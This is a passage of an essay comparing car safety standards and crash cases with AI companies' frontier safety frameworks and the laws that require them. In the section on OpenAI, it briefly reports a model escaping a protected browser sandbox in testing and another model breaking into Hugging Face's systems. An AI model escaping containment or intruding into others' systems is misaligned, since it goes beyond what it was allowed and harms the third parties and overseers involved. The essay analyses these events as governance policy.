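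It is much harder to show that the standard has stopped or delayed a release, although its functional safety assessment can do so in principle. There seems to be no well-documented public case of a carmaker postponing a model because an ISO 26262 assessor rejected it. Such cases may exist, since a carmaker would have good reason to fix the fault quietly. The interviews suggest that safety staff are often under pressure not to delay projects. One of Diemert's participants said that asking for a numerical check of confidence in a safety case basically means asking for a delay, and needs management's support.

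Whether anyone can reject a company's work depends on the company's place in the supply chain. A carmaker can refuse a supplier's part, and has reason to, because it will be responsible for the finished vehicle. The carmaker's own work gets a weaker check, because the carmaker chooses and pays its final assessor. Approval authorities in Europe and elsewhere can refuse a vehicle but don't have to require compliance with ISO 26262, and American carmakers certify their own vehicles.

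Nobody knows whether the standard reduced harm. There is good reason to expect some benefit, because error-correcting memory and lockstep processors must prevent some dangerous failures, and carmakers might have bought fewer of them without a common standard to cite. There is less reason to expect a large benefit where the danger comes from a missing requirement, or from a system that works as designed but confuses its driver. My best guess is that ISO 26262 has prevented some injuries from failing hardware and fewer from flawed software requirements, but carmakers and suppliers keep the records that could confirm this in their own files.

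## 2016 to 2026: cars that learn from data, and the standards written for them

ISO 26262 was always weakest at preventing harm from systems that work as their designers specified. Cars that learn from data have made this weakness a central problem. A throttle controller follows rules that programmers wrote, but a camera system that detects pedestrians usually relies on a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that a computer has adjusted to fit labelled pictures.

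Suppose those pictures include very few people in wheelchairs at night, and the car's software then mistakes a woman in a wheelchair for part of the background. The camera, the processor and the program are all working as they did in the laboratory, so engineers looking for a malfunction won't find one.

The standard's software methods don't help much either. A neural network's code consists mostly of the same few calculations repeated many times, so processing a single picture can run nearly every line. A team can reach full branch coverage without learning whether the network recognises wheelchairs. Engineers also can't trace the network's behaviour back to a complete written requirement, because nobody can describe every way a pedestrian might look.

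When a car has no driver, engineers can seldom assume that someone inside will avoid the harm, so they usually rate controllability C3, and more hazards end up at ASIL D. But the extra work that ASIL D requires still mostly addresses malfunctions.

In May 2016, a Tesla using the company's Autopilot driver assistance drove under a lorry's trailer that was crossing a road in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the white trailer against a bright sky. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect, partly because emergency braking systems of that time were not designed for crossing traffic.

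### ISO 21448 and the search for unknown dangers

ISO 21448, published in 2022 after a preliminary version in 2019, deals with the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It covers hazards that arise because a function isn't good enough for the situation, or because people misuse it in ways the company could have foreseen, such as not watching the road while the car steers. In March 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed two fatal crashes on drivers who relied too heavily on driver-assistance systems, according to Inside Global Tech (2026).

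Engineers sort driving situations by whether anyone knows about them and whether the car handles them safely. For a known dangerous situation, such as low sun shining into the camera, they can add a radar, retrain the network or stop the function from operating in those conditions. They also search for unknown dangerous situations by driving on roads, running simulations and combining known conditions in unusual ways. Once they find one, they can address it in the same ways. The company sets a limit for the remaining risk and has to justify that limit.

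It is very hard to show that few unknown dangers remain. In America, roughly one person dies in a crash for every 90 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive about three times that distance, some 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no worse. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. A major software change during that time would raise doubts about whether the earlier miles still counted.

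Fixing each danger as it appears may not help much if there are many rare ones. Suppose a car can meet 1,000 kinds of dangerous situation, each once in 10 million miles, so that it meets one of them about every 10,000 miles. After engineers have fixed 100 of them, the car will still meet one of the other 900 about every 11,000 miles. ISO 21448 gives engineers a sensible way to search for such situations, but they can't use it to find out how many exist.

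### UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

In April 2020 the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon researcher who testified against Toyota, led the drafting. The standard requires the company to write a safety case and gives a long list of topics that the case must address, including unusual road users, maintenance, and what the car does after a crash. A company can argue that a topic doesn't apply to its vehicle, but it can't skip it without explanation. The standard doesn't set a passing score or prescribe a kind of sensor.

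The list is a partial answer to Leveson's complaint that people writing safety cases overlook evidence against their own case. A team that has to discuss wheelchairs may notice that it has hardly any pictures of them. UL 4600 also requires companies to measure whether the claims in a safety case remain true on the road. If the safety case assumes that the car loses track of a nearby pedestrian less than once in a million miles, the company should count these lapses even when nobody gets hurt. An independent assessor reviews the case, but the assessor may work for the company, as under ISO 26262.

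ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the learned component itself. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard when a technology is changing quickly. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, summarises its main parts. Engineers turn a broad goal such as "do not hit pedestrians" into measurable requirements. They then manage the data from collection and labelling to later maintenance, and analyse whether the dataset itself could make the system unsafe. They also check whether the system meets its written requirements (verification) and whether it is safe in real conditions (validation). They use the evidence to build a safety argument.

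For the missed wheelchair user, the requirement might be to detect at least 99.9 per cent of pedestrians within 40 metres at night, with a separate figure for people using wheelchairs. The separate figure is needed because, if wheelchair users make up one in 2,000 of the pedestrians in the test pictures, a network could miss all of them and still score 99.95 per cent. The data analysis should show how few there are, ideally before training. If the team discovers this just before release, it has to collect and label new pictures, retrain the network and repeat the tests, which usually costs far more than correcting a line of code.

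All three documents depend on someone thinking to ask about wheelchairs. UL 4600's list and the data analysis in ISO/PAS 8800 make it more likely that someone will, and ISO 21448 gives the team a reason to keep looking after it has finished the list.

### Uber and Cruise

Some of the technology companies that began building self-driving cars in the 2010s had little experience with the car industry's safety methods. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

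The NTSB found that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each switch it discarded the record of her movements, so it didn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. Its designers hadn't accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software finally detected an emergency, it waited a second before acting, because Uber wanted to avoid braking for false alarms. At about 40 miles per hour, the car travelled nearly 18 metres in that second.

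Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with that system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 simulations and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. These are the carmaker's own simulations, but they suggest Uber removed a working safeguard before its replacement was good enough.

The employee was looking at a phone, and in November 2019 the NTSB named this as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its test drivers, and failure to guard against people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine does most of the work. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one a few months before the crash. The NTSB traced these failings to an "inadequate safety culture". Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated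 safety manager or safety plan at the time.

ISO 26262 already required safety management and a safety culture, so these failings did not come from a lack of rules for neural networks. A basic hazard analysis would have covered the case of the test driver looking away. After the crash, Uber reorganised its safety work and published a framework for a safety case in 2019, then sold its self-driving division to Aurora, another self-driving company.

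Cruise, by contrast, belonged mostly to a carmaker, General Motors. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and then stopped. The robotaxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled over, as it was programmed to do, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

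Cruise staff met officials the next day and in several meetings tried to play a video that showed the dragging. Connection problems interrupted the video, and the staff did not mention the dragging aloud. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and admitted in a separate agreement with prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

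A team could have found the flaw in the pullover manoeuvre by asking what the car should do if a person might be underneath it. But no technical standard would have made Cruise's staff tell officials about the dragging. The permit suspension took the cars off the road within a day, far faster than any penalty in the car industry's system of contracts and assessors.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has published much more about its safety than Uber or Cruise. It has described how it decides that a new version is ready and how it builds its safety case, drawing on both the car industry's standards and its own methods. It also publishes its mileage, so others can calculate crash rates from its crash reports.

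In a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo later reported a reduction of about 90 per cent in serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles, up to September 2025.

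Waymo employees did the analysis. Comparisons with human drivers also require difficult adjustments, because people often don't report minor crashes and Waymo chooses where its cars operate. But serious crashes are less likely to go unreported, and the differences are too large for small errors to explain. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because at the average American rate human drivers would cause only one or two in 127 million miles. That is too few to show yet that even a much safer fleet kills fewer people.

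A good average can hide particular weaknesses. In 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its motorway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Its cars also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. At a hearing covered by Smart Cities Dive, a member of Congress said that some of the cars had stopped and blocked traffic when a power cut in San Francisco put traffic signals out. School buses and roadworks are common, so at least some of these failures happened in foreseeable situations.

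Waymo's results show that a company can make learned driving software much safer than the average driver on the roads it has chosen. It is unclear from these results how much industry standards contributed, since Waymo also has a lot of money, expanded slowly and uses expensive sensors.

Regulators now have better data on these cars than they ever had on faulty throttles. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes. From June to December 2025 it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Follow-up on crash reports, including those about driver assistance, had contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls by July 2026. One investigation is examining whether Avride's software can competently change lanes and respond to other vehicles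 and to stationary objects partly blocking the lane.

### Whether the law should require the industry's own standards

In December 2020 NHTSA asked for comments on a national safety framework for automated driving that would combine engineering and process measures (NHTSA, 2020). The engineering measures would test how well a car senses its surroundings, recognises what it senses, plans and carries out the plan. The process measures would cover how the company finds and reduces risks during development. Among these, the agency discussed functional safety, the safety of the intended functionality and UL 4600. The industry's own standards could therefore have become part of federal regulation.

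NHTSA thought it might be too early for a binding performance standard. A test written too soon could measure the wrong thing, miss more important dangers and give the public a false sense of security. The agency had not decided whether to make the framework compulsory or issue it as guidance.

Koopman favoured building on the existing standards. In *Autonomous Vehicle Myths*, a 2021 article for EE Times, he rejected the claim that following them would stifle innovation. Companies had helped write the standards, which leave them free to choose their technology. Koopman has also argued that a driving test isn't enough for a machine. An examiner can assume that a teenager who passes will recognise someone in a chicken costume as a person, but can't assume this of a neural network. As the main author of UL 4600, Koopman had an interest in its use, but his argument about driving tests doesn't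 depend on which standard the government picks.

Carmakers generally preferred performance-based rules, with some justification. A company can run a test and know whether it has passed, whereas two honest reviewers may disagree about a safety case. American law also requires federal vehicle standards to be objective. But a fixed test covers only the situations written into it, and a company could train its software to do well in just those. Randomizing the details of the test would make this harder, but it would also make it harder for a company to know in advance whether it will pass.

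The 2020 notice did not lead to a binding rule. In the last weeks of the Biden administration, NHTSA's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2024) proposed a voluntary programme called AV STEP. Independent assessors would have examined participants' safety cases and how closely participants followed industry standards. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the carmakers' trade association expected the reporting burden to outweigh the benefits for most applicants, while the National Safety Council wanted the programme to be mandatory. NHTSA concluded that few companies would take part, and it withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. Car suppliers had accepted ISO 26262 because they would lose orders without it, but companies faced no comparable penalty for staying out of AV STEP.

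The agency has since chosen performance rules. In March 2026 it began work on requirements for automated driving, and its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that he wanted manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. The rule's entry in the federal regulatory agenda describes repeatable tests of driving skills. The agency hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. It may struggle to, since NHTSA (2026) told Congress in March that it was still completing introductory research into the AI used in cars and ways to validate it.

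Meanwhile NHTSA has been removing rules that assume a human driver. It has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars that people can't drive, and in July it announced that Zoox, a robotaxi company whose vehicles have no manual controls, could operate commercially. In October it proposed new equipment rules for driverless cars, including cyan lights (Carter, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*). For now, no federal standard tests how well a driverless car drives.

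Regulators elsewhere have kept the process approach. On 24 June 2026, two days before NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a United Nations forum adopted global rules that require manufacturers to have a safety management system, submit a safety case and monitor their cars after release. China, Japan, Europe and the United States voted in favour, but the rules have no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA adopts them through its own rulemaking.

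Bills in Congress would also require safety cases. One of them, the SELF DRIVE Act, would make manufacturers of automated cars complete a safety case for each version of their driving software. Manufacturers would certify that they had done so and would not need the government's approval before sale. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points to a likely dispute over the requirement that companies explain how their cars respond "appropriately" to people and objects. Federal standards must be objective, so a company whose safety case the regulator rejects could challenge the decision in court.

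Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the January draft would require companies to submit their safety cases only if the government asked. A weak safety case could then stay in a company's files until after a crash. The bill advanced by 12 votes to 11 in February, according to *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (Briceno, 2026). By June, the responsible House committee had still not reached a bipartisan agreement.

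A separate bill for automated trucks has made more progress. It would require a safety case showing that an automated truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. In May, the House transport committee approved it 62 to 2 as part of a large bill on roads and transit, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). Despite that title, this was a committee vote, not a vote of the full House.

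### How many companies use the newer standards

Most respondents to Perforce's 2026 survey of car software developers said that ISO 21448 was not part of their process. This suggests that the standard has not spread through the supply chain the way ISO 26262 did. It doesn't show that most makers of automated driving systems ignore ISO 21448, because some respondents probably work on functions the standard doesn't cover, such as seat heaters.

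ISO/PAS 8800 is at an earlier stage. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed 12 people about how the industry uses it, then asked six more to evaluate their proposals for making it easier to follow. Most worked in Sweden or Germany, and many were specialists in car safety. Some had read or heard of the document, but the study found that their companies were not formally applying it.

Neither the law nor most customers require the standard yet, and its requirements are likely to change. A company that reorganises its work around the first version may have to do so again for the next. One interviewee described the relationship between new technology and its standards as a "chicken and egg thing". The people writing the standard need to learn from companies that have used it, but companies are waiting for a more settled text.

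It also fits poorly with how many companies now write software. Like ISO 26262, it assumes an orderly sequence of documented stages, but many teams release small changes continuously. An interviewee said it made no sense to write a full safety case for each of thousands of updates, and that auditors usually accept evidence of "some job". Another said that programmers commonly write the software first and the systems group finishes the hazard analysis afterwards. One said of a requirement in ISO 26262, "Nobody does that, even though everybody claims here, we are ISO 26262 compliant."

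This is direct testimony of policy-practice decoupling, but from only one person. Most interviewees had no practical experience with ISO/PAS 8800, and the students began by explaining it to them. Many of the obstacles the interviewees described therefore come from working with ISO 26262, and companies that seriously try ISO/PAS 8800 may find different ones. The students worked with IBM and proposed using AI tools to reduce the burden. The interviewees thought these tools could automate much of the data work but wanted people to remain responsible for every part they examined.

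For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers, again mostly connected with the Swedish car industry. They found that AI perception systems often change faster than the documents that describe them. When a supplier introduces a sharper camera, for example, engineers may need to recalibrate the software that combines camera and radar data, revise the requirements and repeat the tests. If they postpone some of this work, the safety file describes an earlier version of the car. Unlike a file written only to satisfy an assessor, this one may have been accurate and useful when the team wrote it, but it could mislead a later assessor in much the same way.

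ISO is revising ISO 26262, and the industry has been expecting the third edition in about 2027. Until then the 2018 edition applies, and a team building a pedestrian detector has to combine it with ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and, for a driverless car, perhaps UL 4600. The Chalmers interviews suggest that combining standards is itself a burden, because their requirements sometimes conflict and each team has to decide which to follow.

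## 2023 to 2026: how AI companies wrote safety frameworks and governments began to require them

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and modelled it on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, which require a higher biosafety level for more dangerous organisms. Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in a similar way, and promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. OpenAI (2023) published a test version of its Preparedness Framework, which it called a "living document", on 18 December 2023. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024.

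Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. Each company promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments, and each company chose its own thresholds. By late 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, listed 12 companies with published policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

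The car industry needed seven years to get from a German outline to a published standard. AI companies did not negotiate a common standard, so they had their frameworks much sooner, but they ended up with twelve separate ones. They also revise these frameworks quickly. Anthropic's latest version appears to be 3.4, the ninth since 2023, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's is 3.1, from April 2026. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025. The company has been rewriting it since August 2026 but does not seem to have published a replacement.

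### One threshold, from the test to the safeguard

All three companies have a threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons. They worry most about someone with a little scientific training and no weapons experience, who might succeed if a model answered questions as a patient expert would.

Suppose a company has trained a new model and asks 60 people with biology degrees to plan, on paper, how they would produce a known pathogen. Half can use the model with its restrictions removed, and half have only a search engine. Experts then grade the plans, and the people with the model average 60 out of 100, against 35 for the others. The company has to decide whether that difference puts the model over the threshold.

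If it does, the company needs two kinds of safeguard. One keeps users from getting dangerous help, for example with a classifier, a second AI system that blocks dangerous requests and answers. The other protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could remove the restrictions. Someone then has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

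The details differ between Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats |
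| Test | No fixed test; the company presents its evidence in regular Risk Reports | "Early warning" tests, with an alert that should go off before a model reaches the threshold | Automated tests, plus deeper studies by experts |
| Safeguards | Classifiers, access controls, rewards for people who find weaknesses, protection against theft | Safety training, monitoring, user checks, protection against theft, and a safety case | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and protection against theft |
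| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | "The appropriate governance function" | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group |
| If safeguards aren't ready | No automatic stop; the company must explain why the benefits justify the risk | No general release until the governance function accepts the remaining risk; internal use can continue | No release until leadership accepts the remaining risk |

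None of the three documents gives a score that counts as significant help, so a gap of 25 points might qualify at one company and not at another. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Car engineers who disagreed about an ASIL at least had percentages for driving time to refer to.

Google DeepMind's alert is meant to go off before a model reaches the threshold. A model may improve after its test, through further training or better software around it, so a company that waits for proof that the model has reached the threshold may learn too late. When a model sets off the alert, the company investigates how close the model is to the threshold and plans a response. It may add safeguards, or it may move the alert if it concludes that the model is still far from dangerous.

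Executives make the decision at all three companies. At ASIL D, by contrast, ISO 26262 requires an assessor from a separate department or company. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it and approves releases under it. After the chief executive and the officer approve each Risk Report, it goes to the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in who sits on the board. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees leadership's decisions.

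### What the companies tightened and loosened

Anthropic found within a year that its own policy was hard to follow. Its dated list of revisions (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 review of where the company had fallen short. One round of tests had finished three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the policy's sixfold safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work, and set up better tracking of its compliance.

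The weak tests could have missed a dangerous ability, so they matter much more than the three-day delay. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, which few car suppliers would do. But it responded to the missed deadline by relaxing it, and outsiders had no way to check whether the tests improved in return.

A smaller change in May 2025 raises the same difficulty. Anthropic's standard for protecting its more dangerous models already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, and eight days later it released the first model it applied the standard to. The company may have worked out what protection was realistic, or it may have noticed that it would miss its own requirement.

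Version 3, the rewrite of February 2026, went much further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2025 required safeguards to be in place before the company deployed a model that had passed a threshold. If Anthropic couldn't install them immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations on its own.

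Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ from its own plans, for example, at the level above the worked example, where a model could replace the rare specialists needed to design new biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that any company with such a model have security roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which would protect against very capable attackers. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and advise policymakers on early detection.

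Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Its main argument, made in the policy itself, was that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

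Anthropic does promise to delay in one case: if it has a model that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Version 3 also added new checks. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and shares the full text with at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version leaves out too much. Once a year, an outside firm reviews whether the company followed its main procedures. In ISO 26262's terms this is an audit, because it doesn't judge whether the models are safe. An outside review of the risk analysis itself is closer to an assessment. It is required only when the report covers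 one of those highly capable models and the public version omits important information, or when the Trust asks for one. Since April 2026 the Trust has also had to approve the reviewers, who may publish their criticism but cannot block a release.

### The clauses about rivals

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had updated its own framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the update would let OpenAI consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI set conditions in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promising to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce any adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The Decoder also notes the condition that the overall risk must not rise.

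Google DeepMind considers rivals, among other factors, when it judges the remaining risk. If another public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, Google's release is less likely to add much danger. The company may also judge that its protection against theft is adequate if that protection matches what others use for similar models.

This reasoning is somewhat persuasive for misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon can pick the least protected model, so extra protection on the others may achieve little. A carmaker can't use the same argument to excuse bad brakes, because the people in its own cars still get hurt even if a competitor's brakes are worse. The argument is also weaker for harm that a model causes by itself, and Google DeepMind doesn't include rivals' models in the factors it lists for judging releases for that kind of harm.

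This reasoning becomes a problem when several companies use it in turn. Suppose one company's classifier stops 99 of every 100 attempts to get weapons advice, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only 90. The first company could drop to 91 and truthfully say that it had added almost no danger, since attackers would use the rival's model anyway. If the rival later improves to 99, the first company's model becomes the weaker one. OpenAI's condition that it stay ahead of the rival limits how far it can drop but doesn't require it to go back up. Anthropic instead requires its board and Trust to explicitly approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on a comparison with rivals.

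### Which dangers count

Fortune also reported that OpenAI had abandoned its promise never to release a model above "medium risk". The change was smaller than that suggests, because the 2023 limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI could already have released a highly capable model if it thought the safeguards brought the risk down to medium. The new version dropped the low and medium levels and kept High and Critical. Models at both levels need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

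In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracked. Under the 2023 version, a model reached the critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and that rules for users, such as limits on political campaigning, would deal with it. The blogger thezvi disagreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that a company isn't excused from responsibility for the persuasive AI it builds just because society also has to respond to it. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later, though it describes the threshold as exploratory.

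Another critic's paper, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the revision better organised and welcomes its attention to models that might act against the company's wishes while staff use them internally. But it also complains that the text seldom says how confident OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, and so isn't "much of a commitment". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praises Google's new version for adding "tracked" levels, which cover significant risks below the main thresholds, and for strengthening protection against theft. It similarly criticises the new governance section as thin, and the section is indeed only a single paragraph that names no committee or executive.

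On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached its safety framework's Critical level for hacking. One way to reach that level is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100 per cent on a public test that uses known flaws. It might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. In separate work led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level.

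The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but left those safeguards to be written later. OpenAI therefore had to work out much of what its highest threshold required after a model had probably crossed it. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company needed to go beyond the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that most of the framework dated from 2023.

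### What the law requires

A law on safety frameworks can require a company to publish one, to follow it, or to make it adequate. Suppose a framework promises a classifier that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. A duty to publish lets the public read that promise. If the law also requires the company to follow its framework, switching the classifier off is illegal. Running a classifier that is easy to get around is illegal only if the law requires the framework to be adequate.

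| | Publish | Follow | Make adequate | Maximum fine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Mostly to the regulator | Yes, for companies that sign the Code | Largely yes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 |

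California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must describe in a safety framework how they set thresholds, test for catastrophic risk and choose safeguards, but the law sets no minimum for any of these. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or whether they follow their frameworks.

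The company can still change the framework, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. A company that expects to break a promise can therefore withdraw it first, but has to do so publicly.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also separated their legal documents from their voluntary ones. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law. TensorFeed, a technology site, describes the new document as the part OpenAI can be held to by law. Anthropic likewise covers SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, and says it wants to keep its main policy focused on the worst risks. Separating the documents is a reasonable way to keep them readable, but it also means that a company could break a promise in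 its voluntary policy without necessarily breaking the law.

New York's original RAISE Act would have gone further than California's law by imposing a duty of adequacy. It would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments brought it close to California's law, but New York will give companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

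The European Union's AI Act is stricter because it requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models, so a published plan isn't enough. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it must write a safety framework, follow it and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must send the framework to the EU's AI Office, but need to publish only a summary, and only if that helps reduce the risks. A company can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but must then show that it complies in some other way.

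The European Commission has been able to fine these companies since 2 August 2026. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. For a company with €40 billion in yearly turnover, the largest fine would be €1.2 billion, over a thousand times California's limit for one violation. The power is only four months old, so nobody knows yet how strictly the Commission will judge adequacy.

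The Code has already affected what OpenAI writes about safety. It requires every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on manipulation, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework a year earlier. Marchetti, in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*, notes that critics had objected to the removal. OpenAI can no longer leave the subject out, but the new section doesn't prove that the company tests its models differently.

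### Three proposals in Congress

The United States has no federal law that requires a safety framework. Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, which the AI policy publication Transformer compared in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). None had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

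Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model, similar to European type approval for cars. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a company might not know in advance what would lead the regulator to block its model.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft and has one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is a long time in a field where Anthropic has issued five versions of its policy since February.

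All three proposals would allow someone outside the company to decide that its safeguards were inadequate, which neither California nor New York provides for. The regulator would need people able to make that judgement. TRW doubted that inspectors could do this for ISO 26262, and a safety argument for an AI model is probably harder to check than one for a throttle.

### How frameworks differ from formal risk standards

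In October 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al.), a memo that compares five companies' frameworks with international standards for managing risk. It focuses on ISO 31000, a general standard, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI. It also draws on rules for other dangerous products, such as medical devices.

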